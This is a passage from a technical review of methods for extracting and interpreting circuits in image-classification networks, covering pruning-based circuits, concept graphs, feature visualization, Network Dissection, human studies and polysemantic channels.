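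The size of the intervention depends on how one counts edges. If an edge counts as pruned only when both of its ends are in the circuit, 6% of the edges corresponds to about 24% of the channels, since 0.24 squared is about 0.06. If one end is enough, it corresponds to only about 3%.

The intervention here, circuit pruning, sets all the circuit's channels in all its layers to zero and restores the stored activations everywhere else. Every channel in the circuit's last layer therefore ends up with either zero or its stored value, no matter what happened in earlier layers, and everything after that layer depends only on these values. This means circuit pruning has exactly the same effect on the output as setting only the circuit's last-layer channels to zero, although Rajaram and colleagues call it more aggressive than edge pruning. The traffic light result is good evidence that the circuit's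 last-layer channels carry the misleading text, but it provides no evidence about the earlier channels or the edges between them.

### Fixed sizes, missing inhibition and later changes

Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the method returns only one shape of circuit, with a set number of channels in each layer, and that it needs a well-defined set of images. They also checked how much the choice of *k* matters. For circuits of successive sizes, the number of channels in both divided by the number in either never fell below 0.85. If one circuit had 50 channels per layer and the next had 55, an overlap of 0.85 would mean that about 48 of the 50 reappeared. The ranking is evidently quite stable, but its stability doesn't determine how many channels to include.

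Later methods let the circuit's size vary. *Granular Concept Circuits* sets its threshold with a statistical rule for unusually large values, so a channel may have many outgoing edges or none. It also returns several circuits for one image instead of a single merged circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. Anani and colleagues keep only the channels that an extraction method selects consistently when they vary the images, so their circuits also differ in size.

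Replacement values have also improved. *Seeing Through Circuits* takes them from a copy of the image in which a program has erased the object and filled the gap with plausible background. This removes the evidence for the object without adding evidence for another object, such as a banana. Because the background is the same in both images, edges that carry only background tend to drop out of the circuit. The paper also tests sufficiency by keeping the circuit and replacing the activations on all other edges. Rajaram and colleagues only disable the circuit and leave the rest intact, so their experiments don't show that the circuit could recognise a car by itself.

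The same paper returned to misleading text, using a different version of CLIP and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It located circuits for 13 misleading words and subtracted the direction associated with the text from the circuits' activations. When large words were written across the picture, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. With the defence against another style of attack, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Measurements like these are needed to judge whether an intervention removes the unwanted behaviour or just harms the network.

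Plain gradients have since had mixed results. In a vision transformer, *Seeing Through Circuits* found that circuits from a related gradient score performed little better than random ones. Hanna and colleagues' version, which uses integrated gradients, gave better circuits, and removing edges one at a time gave the best. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, however, gradients did slightly better than measured ablations.

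Cross-layer attribution still handles inhibition poorly because it keeps the channels with the highest sums. A dog channel that suppresses the car channel has a negative score, so it drops out. A channel whose positive and negative scores within the circuit cancel will usually drop out too. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score for this reason, and note that choosing the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better but omits components with important negative effects. Cross-layer attribution could similarly take the absolute value of each $T_{mn}$ before adding, but it would still miss complete inhibition, where the gradient is zero.

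## How small a part of the network can reproduce a feature, a class or an object part?

Cross-layer attribution returns a set number of channels per layer, so it can't show how many the network needs. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) instead picked a channel, removed most of the connections leading to it, and measured how closely its responses still followed the original ones.

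They remove single kernels instead of whole channels, because kernels are the edges of a circuit diagram. They also trace the circuit back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues' car diagram stops one layer down, at windows, car bodies and wheels, and does not show how the network detects them.

### Removing kernels while one channel keeps its responses

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the channel's response to image *x* in the full network, with θ standing for all its kernels. The task is to find a reduced set $\bar\theta$ of at most κ kernels that minimises

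$$\sum_{x \in D}\big|f(x;\theta) - f(x;\bar\theta)\big|$$

Hamblin and colleagues either keep a kernel's trained weights or set them all to zero. Ordinary pruning, which aims to make networks smaller and faster, usually retrains the remaining weights. Hamblin and colleagues do not retrain them because they want a circuit that already exists in the network.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so they score each kernel and keep the κ highest. They took three scores from the pruning literature and replaced the training loss in each with the response of the target channel. The first, ActGrad, uses the map $m_{ij}(p)$ that a kernel contributes to the next layer:

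$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left|m_{ij}(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_{ij}(p)}\right|$$

The second, SNIP, uses the kernel's *n* weights:

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left|K_{ij}(d)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial K_{ij}(d)}\right|$$

The third, FORCE, applies SNIP in ten rounds. After each round it removes some kernels and recalculates the scores in the smaller network, since a kernel may become more or less important once others are gone.

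ActGrad and SNIP add up the same products in a different order. Each product is the contribution of one kernel weight to *f* at one position. ActGrad adds the products over the weights first and then takes absolute values, while SNIP adds them over the positions first. Suppose a kernel has two weights and acts at two positions. If the weights contribute +2 and −2 at both positions, they cancel at each position and ActGrad gives 0, but SNIP gives 4. If both weights contribute +2 at one position and −2 at the other, ActGrad gives 4 and SNIP gives 0, although the kernel contributes to *f* at both positions.

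Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet-18. They also tested a version of AlexNet they had fine-tuned to push many kernels towards zero, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each network they chose 60 channels from the third convolutional layer onwards and scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two per class. They then kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that have a path to the target channel, and correlated the channel's activations in the resulting circuit with its original activations.

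The three gradient scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. All three beat ranking by weight size, even in the network trained to be sparse. Ranking by size does not account for the fact that a large kernel can matter only for other channels.

Channels differ a lot in how much pruning they tolerate. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the sparse version, every channel's correlation stayed above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. When 20% or fewer of the kernels were left, some channels deteriorated quickly, while a few were still well preserved at 0.1%.

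### A channel with 13 kernels

The 56th channel of AlexNet's third convolutional layer, conv3:56, has 12,864 kernels leading up to it. When Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13 of them, about 0.1%, the channel's activations on the 2,000 images stayed highly correlated with the originals.

All thirteen kernels in the circuit fit in one diagram. The width of each line shows the kernel's ActGrad score, and the colour shows the average sign of its weights. Hamblin and colleagues also generated the feature visualizations from the circuit instead of the full network, so they match the computation in the diagram. The thickest lines suggest a simple account, that conv3:56 responds to a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its receptive field (the part of the image that can affect it). The visualization from the full network suggests something far more complicated.

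The dot may be most of what activates the channel, but the other 12,851 kernels may also handle cases that barely affect the correlation. Suppose a channel is active for 202 of 2,000 images, 200 with a magenta dot and 2 with some rare pattern. A circuit that detects only the dot has a correlation of 0.994 with the full channel, although it never responds to the rare pattern. Correlation also ignores scale, so a circuit whose responses are all half as strong as the original ones has a correlation of 1.

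conv3:56 is a favourable example, too. In the sparse AlexNet, 5.7% of the ActGrad circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the target when 1% of the kernels remained. At 0.5% this was true of 29.8%, and at 0.1% of 80.7%. Most channels therefore can't have a 13-kernel circuit, at least not one that this procedure finds.

A channel that has lost all its kernels still passes a constant to later layers because of its bias, so a diagram without that channel would leave out something the circuit uses. For their diagrams, Hamblin and colleagues delete such channels along with their biases. This had an effect only when less than 10% of the kernels remained, and the effect was usually small.

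### Subcircuits for a single image

The gradient scores depend on the images, so scoring the kernels on one image gives a subcircuit for the channel's response to that image. Hamblin and colleagues tried this on conv4:53, an AlexNet channel that responds to concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs in many sizes and rotations, measured the channel's response to each, and pruned the network using the scores from one arc that activated it strongly.

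The resulting subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A second subcircuit, for an arc at another rotation, behaved the same way. The two subcircuits shared less than a tenth of the kernels in either one. So the circle detector seems to combine separate arc detectors, each of which works over a range of sizes. The responses to the other arcs are better evidence than a correlation on the images used for scoring, because those arcs played no part in choosing the kernels.

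Right-angled corners inhibit conv4:53, pushing its value below zero. Hamblin and colleagues pruned subcircuits for a corner that preserved this inhibition across sizes, and different angles again had separate subcircuits. Cross-layer attribution would tend to miss such a circuit because it drops channels with negative scores, whereas ActGrad takes absolute values. The same pruning can also separate a channel's response to terriers from its response to metal cylinders.

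### From one channel to a whole category

A category is harder to reproduce than a channel because its score must be the highest of 1,000 when the object is present and lower than at least one other when it is absent. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories.

One extraction method scores each weight by its attribution to the category score, averaged over images of the category. It treats the value a weight passes on as that weight's activation. At least four images were needed for a stable ranking. The method then sets weights to zero, starting with the lowest scores, first in the fully connected layers at the end of the network and then in the convolutional layers.

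Andrade and Konkle stop pruning a category's circuit when a measure they call circuit substitution accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. To compute it, they take the category's score from the pruned circuit and the other 999 scores from the full network. They measure how often the network correctly picks the category and subtract how often it picks the category when the object is absent, using 20 images from each category. Pruning can shift the category's score up or down on all images, so they also fit a new bias for that score at each step.

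On 30 new images per category, the circuits reached an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. Their average sparsity was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. Papers use "sparsity" for either the share of connections kept or the share removed, and Andrade and Konkle don't specify which they mean, but about half remain either way. Most of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers, so a percentage over all weights would mainly describe those layers.

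This is a fairer test than running a circuit only on pictures of its own class, because false alarms count against the circuit. How much they count depends on what they are divided by. Suppose a circuit recognises 10 of the 20 pictures of minivans and also labels 20 of the 19,980 other pictures "minivan". Subtracting the false alarms as a share of all the other pictures lowers the accuracy only from 50% to 49.9%, although two thirds of the "minivan" labels are wrong.

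Andrade and Konkle measured the overlap between every pair of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Some categories have clearly distinct circuits, but most pairs overlap heavily. Circuits this large would overlap somewhat by chance. Two random circuits that each keep 45.3% of the connections would have an overlap of 0.29, and two that each keep 54.7% would have an overlap of 0.38. Andrade and Konkle call the result a "semi-modular neural code", which seems reasonable. However, a circuit with about half of the network's connections is too large for a person to read.

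### Concepts as directions in the Visual Concept Connectome

One way to make a class circuit readable is to split the class into parts and connect them. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) does this using directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's channels, as the nodes. It requires 50 images of a class, a trained network and a choice of layers, but no part labels. The method has three steps.

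1. **Cut the images into segments.** In the deepest chosen layer, an algorithm groups positions with similar activations. It then splits each of these segments using the activations of the next layer down, and so on towards the input. A statistical measure, the silhouette score, chooses the number of pieces at each split.
2. **Find the concepts.** The segments go back through the network one at a time, with everything outside the segment set to zero. In each layer, the method averages the resulting activation maps over all positions and sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It drops clusters with too few segments, using a minimum that varies between layers. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
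3. **Connect the concepts.** For each concept in an earlier layer, a linear classifier learns to distinguish its segments from random images. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, $v_j$, points towards the concept. An edge is strong if moving a little in this direction usually brings the later layer's activations closer to the centre $q_l$ of a later concept.

For a segment *x* of the later concept, with activations *z* in the earlier layer, the third step computes

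$$S(x) = -\nabla_z \lVert f_l(z) - q_l \rVert_2 \cdot v_j$$

where $f_l$ is the part of the network between the two layers. (The published formula lacks the minus sign. Kowal and colleagues describe a positive value as movement towards the later concept, so this is presumably a slip.) The strength of the edge is the share of the later concept's segments for which *S* is positive.

This share measures how consistent the effect is, not how large it is. An earlier concept with a tiny positive effect on every segment gets a strength of 1, while one with a large positive effect on 60% of segments gets 0.6. A strength of 0.1 means that the earlier concept has a negative effect on the later one in 90% of segments, which is consistent inhibition. In a diagram where darker lines represent higher values, however, this looks like a weak edge.

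To remove accidental edges, Kowal and colleagues compare each one with results from 20 sets of random images and keep those that differ at a significance level of 0.05. The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) gives averages for ResNet-50:

| Residual stage | Segment size (share of the image) | Concepts | Average edge strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.0 | 0.55 |
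| 3 | 23.9% | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 47.9% | 3.0 | 0.92 |

If all the pairs were unrelated, about four of the roughly 80 possible edges between the first two stages would pass the test by chance, unless one corrects for the number of tests.

When Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three networks, the number of concepts per layer peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", for example, concepts for wheels and asphalt lead to a concept for a wheel on the road. These counts don't show how many features the network has, because clustering starts with 25 groups, which limits each layer to 25 concepts, and the peak of 20 is close to that limit.

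They validated the concepts on 50 classes by subtracting one randomly chosen concept from the activations in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. But activations after a ReLU are never negative, so subtracting the centre of a cluster lowers every channel that is active in it, while subtracting a random direction with positive and negative entries raises some channels and lowers others. Some of the difference may therefore come from lowering activity in general.

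To test the edges, they averaged the strengths along all paths from a concept to the class and compared this average with the sum of the class scores of the concept's segments. The two correlated positively, but the sum also depends on how many segments a concept has, so the correlation is only modest support for the edges.

A graph of directions has an advantage where the network spreads a feature over many channels, as it does with cars in InceptionV1 after mixed4c. But the graph doesn't show which channels or kernels compute the feature, and there is no obvious way to run it as a small network and test whether it still recognises a tow truck. Extraction takes about 15 minutes for four layers but 36 hours for all of them.

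### Groups of channels in NeurFlow

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) keep channels as the unit of analysis and sort them into groups. They take images that the network assigns to a class and cut them into about 2,500 overlapping patches in total, at full, half and quarter size. For each channel they study, they collect the 50 patches that activate it most.

The channels that matter to a target channel are those in the previous layer whose removal changes this list the most. If $V_a$ is the list for channel *a* and $V_a^{\bar S}$ is the list after removing a set *S* of channels, the aim is to find the set of at most τ channels that minimises

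$$\big|V_a^{\bar S} \cap V_a\big|$$

With τ = 16 and 512 channels there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so Cao and colleagues rank the channels by the absolute value of their integrated gradients on the 50 patches and take the top 16. They start at the class score, then repeat this for each selected channel, layer by layer, towards the input.

This definition of importance can miss large changes in the target's response. If removing some channels halved the response to every patch, the order of the patches would stay the same, so the channels would count as unimportant.

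The next step sorts each channel's 50 patches into clusters of similar patches, with the number of clusters again based on the silhouette score. Each edge gets a separate strength for each cluster, so a channel can contribute to one kind of patch and not to another. Two channels belong to the same group if a cluster from one resembles a cluster from the other. A channel that responds to several things can therefore join several groups. The strength between two groups is the sum of the strengths between their members.

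Cao and colleagues ran the method on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1. They checked the choice of channels in several ways:

- **Against random sets.** For 50 target channels, removing the selected channels almost always changed the list of patches more than removing a random set of the same size. In the few exceptions the difference was negligible.
- **By ablation.** Removing the selected channels in layer 5a of GoogLeNet brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random ones had little effect. Keeping only the selected channels preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones, although smaller values of τ made the results unstable. With τ at 20 or 24, the loss of accuracy was negligible.
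- **With other lists.** Collecting between 30 and 190 patches instead of 50 left at least 14 of the 16 channels unchanged.

The second test covers both necessity and sufficiency, but its limit of 16 channels applies to each target channel, not to each layer. The class score can have up to 16 channels in the layer before it, and each of those can have 16 in the next layer down, which allows up to 256. One layer further down, the limit is 4,096, which is more than the number of channels in any layer of ResNet-50. The actual numbers are lower because target channels share some of the same inputs, but a circuit that covers many layers can still be large.

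Cao and colleagues also compared their selection with one based on large weights, which is how Olah and colleagues chose the inputs for their diagrams. For 100 channels, they measured what share of the 50 patches stayed on the list after they removed each method's top 16 inputs. With their own selection, the share was lower by 0.082 in ResNet-50 (about four patches) and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet (less than one patch). By this measure, large weights are nearly as good a guide in GoogLeNet, the network Olah and colleagues studied.

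In ResNet-50, the class "bee" had groups for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds. Most pictures the network wrongly labelled "bee" scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When Cao and colleagues switched off either of these groups, the predictions changed to other classes, while switching off random channels had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the network uses flowers as evidence for bees, which earlier work had inferred only from a correlation with image captions.

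### Several circuits for one image

The graphs from Kowal and colleagues and from NeurFlow each describe a class. *Granular Concept Circuits* starts from a single image and can return circuits for things with no class of their own, such as the sky behind a scoreboard. It finds channels whose activation on this image is among their top 1% over all images and makes each one the root of its own circuit.

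From each root, the search follows edges towards the output, using the method's two conditions, functional dependence and shared top images. The resulting circuits need not reach the class score or affect it. NeurFlow instead starts at the class score and works backwards, so it only finds channels that lead to that class.

The main setting for the functional dependence threshold is a percentile, which the paper recommends keeping between 90 and 95. Lower percentiles, down to 60, added channels without increasing the effect on the output. Choosing roots from the top 10% instead of the top 1% gives more circuits, some of them less relevant to the picture.

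To test the circuits, the researchers set every channel in them to zero for 100 random ImageNet pictures and measured the average output score. They did the same with an equal number of random channels and with an equal number of channels from outside the circuits.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
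| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that the network needs for these pictures. That isn't very surprising, since the circuits are built from channels that are unusually active, and many of the channels in the comparison sets were probably inactive already. An equal number of the most active channels would be a harder comparison. The paper also takes the small drop in the last column as evidence that the circuits are complete. However, testing whether they are sufficient would require removing everything outside them, not just an equal number of channels.

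In the paper's user study, 33 participants rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the picture and 4.0 for diversity. When shown circuits from this method and from Kowal and colleagues, 70% thought this method's circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts. The study measures how convincing people find the pictures, which is useful for an explanation, but it doesn't test whether the edges are right.

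The method can also look for circuits shared by pictures from several classes, and it found a common wheel circuit for tanks, minibuses and moving vans. One concept may also be spread over several circuits, especially with strict thresholds, which the paper lists as a limitation. So the 17 circuits for the scoreboard needn't correspond to 17 separate concepts.

### Does a small circuit compute the response in the same way?

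The methods reduce the network to different things, so their sizes are hard to compare.

| Method | What it keeps | What it selects for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | Kernels | One channel's responses to chosen images | One circuit per channel, or per channel and image |
| Andrade and Konkle | Weights | Correct use of one category label | One circuit per category |
| Kowal and colleagues | Directions | Segments with similar activations | One graph per class |
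| Cao and colleagues | Groups of channels | The patches that activate a channel most | One tree per class |
| *Granular Concept Circuits* | Channels | Effect on the next layer and shared top images | Several circuits per image |

The first two show most directly how much of the network is enough, because they run the reduced network and compare its output with the full network's. A close match doesn't guarantee that both reach the output the same way. The circuit uses the network's own weights, which limits how much its computation can differ, but Khakzar and colleagues showed that removing parts can activate neurons that were silent in the full network.

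Redundancy can produce a perfect match with half of the computation missing. Take the earlier example of a channel that computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u - v)$$

and suppose that *u* detects spokes and *v* detects tyres. If every wheel in the dataset has both, *u* and *v* are always 1 or 0 together. Keeping only *u* reproduces *y* exactly on every image, and so does keeping only *v*. One circuit suggests that the network recognises wheels by their spokes, and the other that it recognises them by their tyres. In fact it can use either. A picture of a wheel with a solid disc in place of spokes would reveal the difference, because the full channel and the tyre circuit would respond with 1 and the spoke circuit with 0.

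Hamblin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When they kept 10% of the kernels in the sparse AlexNet, the circuits chosen by raw ActGrad scores included almost all kernels in the first layer. After they rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits kept only 35–60% of those kernels and more in other layers. Rescaling improved the match with the original responses for some channels and worsened it for others, so the match doesn't favour one shape of circuit overall.

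A stricter test would compare the circuit's internal channels with the same channels in the full network. If both compute the response in the same way, these channels should have similar activations in both, and changing one should change the target by a similar amount. There would be few channels to check in a circuit as small as that of conv3:56, which has only 13 kernels. Testing on images from outside the original set also helps, especially images that separate features which usually occur together, such as the wheel without spokes.

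## How are the channels of a circuit read as features?

A circuit with 13 kernels fits into one diagram, but readers can't interpret the diagram until its channels have labels. A label such as "wheel" is a person's hypothesis about when a channel is active. Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence before they settled on the label "curve detector". Many labels in circuit diagrams are based on far less evidence, often just a row of pictures.

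### Pictures of a channel's strongest responses

The simplest method is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that activate the channel most, ranked by either the average or the maximum of the channel's activation map.

Optimised images and top photographs both show only what activates a channel most strongly. Suppose a channel has the value 10 for a wheel and 7 for a round plate, and the dataset contains 200 photographs of wheels and 2,000 of plates. The top nine photographs all show wheels, so the channel gets the label "wheel". But plates account for 14,000 of its total activation of 16,000, and later channels receive the plate activations too, at 70% of the strength that a wheel would produce. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions this limitation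 as a criticism of optimised images, but it applies just as much to top photographs. An easy remedy is to look at photographs from the whole range of activations.

Optimised images come from solving

$$x^{*}_j = \arg\max_x\;\Big[\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_j(p;x) - \gamma R(x)\Big]$$

by changing the pixels step by step. The term *R* penalises images that look like noise, and γ sets how much this counts. Without such a term (or some equivalent trick) the result is usually hard to recognise, so the picture reflects the researcher's choices as well as the network's. The advantage is that an optimiser can separate things that photographs always show together. If a channel responds to a dog's eye, the top photographs will contain whole dogs, but the optimised image may contain only eyes.

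An optimised image shows one maximum of a channel's activation, but a channel with several triggers may have several maxima, so researchers often generate a varied set of images. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), InceptionV1 processes images optimised for its last-layer units along very different paths from natural images through most of the network. The picture beside a node in a circuit diagram may therefore depend on connections that the network hardly uses for photographs. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* demonstrates that people can also alter a trained model so that its optimised images and circuits change with little loss of accuracy.

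### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the person's judgement with a measurement. It requires images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and so on. For each channel, it finds a threshold $T_j$ that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. With $M_j(x)$ for the marked pixels and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels that people labelled as concept *c*, the score is

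$$\mathrm{IoU}_{jc} = \frac{\sum_x |M_j(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_j(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Network Dissection compares the image regions where a channel is strongly active with the regions that people labeled with each concept. The score for a concept is the area in both sets of regions divided by the area in either. The channel gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

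A threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose the images contain 5,000 pixels of wheel, the channel marks 1,000 pixels, and 231 of these are on wheels. The score is 231 / 5,769, or just over 0.04, so the channel can count as a wheel detector although 77% of the area it marks is not wheel. But a much higher threshold would exclude some accurate channels in late layers, because their maps are coarse. One cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image. If a wheel measures 16 by 16 pixels, even a channel that marks exactly the right cell scores only 0.25.

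The method can only return labels from its list. If nobody outlined wheel arches, a wheel-arch channel will be labeled "wheel" or "car", or get no label. The threshold also discards 99.5% of positions, so in the example above it could treat the channel as inactive on every plate.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If the pictures show what a channel responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its activation on new images. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the gain in correct predictions when people have it.

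Borowski and colleagues tested how well people can predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1 from example images. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with natural photographs. Without reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs.

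Photographs and optimised images both help a lot, but optimised images help less. This also held for a second group of 23 people, for both experts and laypeople, and for channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable. Accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for optimised images when people saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which is all that a diagram with one picture per node provides.

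However, the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Borowski and colleagues say they designed it to measure an upper bound.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel, each partly covered by a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. This task is closer to testing the understanding that a circuit diagram is supposed to give, since someone who knows that a channel detects wheels should know that covering the wheel lowers its activation.

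Five groups of 50 people took the test. Without pictures, they were right 60% of the time. They scored 67% with optimised images, and 66–67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch. Someone who knew nothing about the channel could get 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered. Lack of effort doesn't explain these scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1–6% better.

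The size of the gain depends on the details of the test. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a pilot study with 42 people that placed the squares in the same way. The control group was already right in 83% of trials, which left little room for any picture to improve accuracy, and the researchers moved one of the squares for the main study. Results also vary by channel. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did very well on some channels, including one with a clear yellow-and-black pattern, but little better than chance on many others.

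*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of them. Two recent designs were harder. One might expect newer networks to be easier, because a larger network has more channels and so less need to use one channel for several purposes. The study used the easier task from 2020 and collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, with 30 people per unit. People's accuracy with natural photographs was around 80% for all nine networks, although the networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%.

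They also made the task harder by choosing new photographs with less extreme activations, and report that people's performance then dropped dramatically. This is the best direct evidence on moderate activations. People who have seen images that produce extreme activations in a channel can recognise other such images, but these images are a poor guide to the middle of the range, where most of the channel's activations fall.

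### Automatic captions

Testing every channel of a network on people is too expensive, so *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives the same choice between two images to a program, which picks the one more similar to the reference images. The program can also test combinations of channels, for which the human studies provide no data.

A program can also write the label. One approach uses CLIP, the network that compares images with text. CLIP turns each of a channel's top images *x* into a vector $e(x)$ and each candidate phrase *t* into a vector $e(t)$, and the channel gets the phrase with the highest average similarity:

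$$t_j = \arg\max_t\;\frac{1}{|T_j^{\text{top}}|}\sum_{x\in T_j^{\text{top}}}\cos\big(e(x),\,e(t)\big)$$

where $T_j^{\text{top}}$ is the set of top images. Such a caption inherits everything that the top images leave out, and it adds CLIP's own habits. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, which mention wheels far more often than, say, a dark arc above a bright disc.

Work on language models has gone further in scoring the captions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a common pipeline in which a language model captions a feature, and a second step measures how well the caption predicts the feature's activations. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4 simulates the activations. In EleutherAI's version, Delphi, the model only identifies which examples activate the feature. This simpler task, together with the use of open-source models, made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

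The score depends on which examples the test includes. For the channel that responds to wheels and plates, the caption "wheel" would distinguish top images from random ones very well. But if the test sampled evenly from all 2,200 images that activate the channel, the caption would account for only 9% of them.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a channel's example images themselves. It turns the images into vectors, then measures how clear their common theme is and whether they fall into several distinct groups. Some channels have no common theme, which no choice of caption can fix, and the second measure is meant to detect them.

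### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Channel 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate the channel contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, or the shiny front of a car, but no blend of them. Olah and colleagues conclude that the channel is not responding to something these have in common, such as two round, shiny things side by side, and they call such a channel polysemantic.

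A polysemantic channel is hard to label, and its connections are even harder to interpret. Suppose a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings. Each meaning of the source could matter to each meaning of the target, so a single kernel carries 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections, and one can't inspect or ablate one of them without the other 24. A path through three such channels has 125 combinations. A positive weight raises the target whenever the source is active, whatever activated it. Only one of the 25 connections may be useful, such as "car front" raising "car", but if the source also responds to cat faces, they raise the target through the same weights, and other channels have to cancel the effect.

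Olah and colleagues believe that polysemantic channels result from superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over channels that also represent other features. In their example, the car feature has its own channel in mixed4c but is spread over dog channels in the next layer. They reason that the network could have avoided this mixing because it had already computed a clean car feature. The mixing therefore probably has a benefit, likely that it saves channels.

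In a toy example, one channel with value *t* responds to terriers and another with value *h* responds to hounds. The network also adds 1 to both channels when the image contains a car. In the next layer, a car channel computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t + h - 1)$ and a terrier channel computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - h)$.

| In the photograph | *t* | *h* | Car channel | Terrier channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
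| Hound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and terrier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Terrier and hound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two channels carry three features (car, terrier and hound), and the next layer can separate them as long as only one is present. When an image contains a car and a terrier, the car channel is twice as active as it should be. When it contains a terrier and a hound, the network detects a car and no terrier. Olah and colleagues likewise note that cars and dogs can share channels if they don't occur together, and in ImageNet they rarely do.

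A layer of *n* channels has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Each of these could carry a feature with only slight interference from the others, so a layer with hundreds of channels could represent many more features than it has channels.

A circuit extraction method can therefore keep the right channels and still mislead the reader. A car circuit through this layer would consist of channels whose top images show dogs. The labels would accurately describe those images but not what the channels contribute to detecting cars.

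### PURE: splitting a channel by its inputs

A channel's activation has the same form for a cat face and a car front, but different earlier channels produce it in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use this difference in *PURE* to split a channel. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit and that the circuits meet at the shared channel.

The method starts with the 100 images that activate channel *k* most. For each image, it computes how much every channel *i* in the layer below contributed:

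$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

The contribution of each channel below is again its activation times gradient, with channel *k* as the target. For each image, these contributions form a vector. The *k*-means algorithm then sorts the 100 vectors into a chosen number of clusters, usually two. Each cluster's centre represents a "virtual" channel. A new image activates the virtual channel whose centre is nearest to the image's vector of contributions.

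Suppose a channel receives input from detectors for whiskers, fur and headlights. A cat face might give the contributions (6, 1, 0) and a car front (0, 0, 7). With no bias, the channel's activation is 7 both times, but the contribution vectors are far apart.

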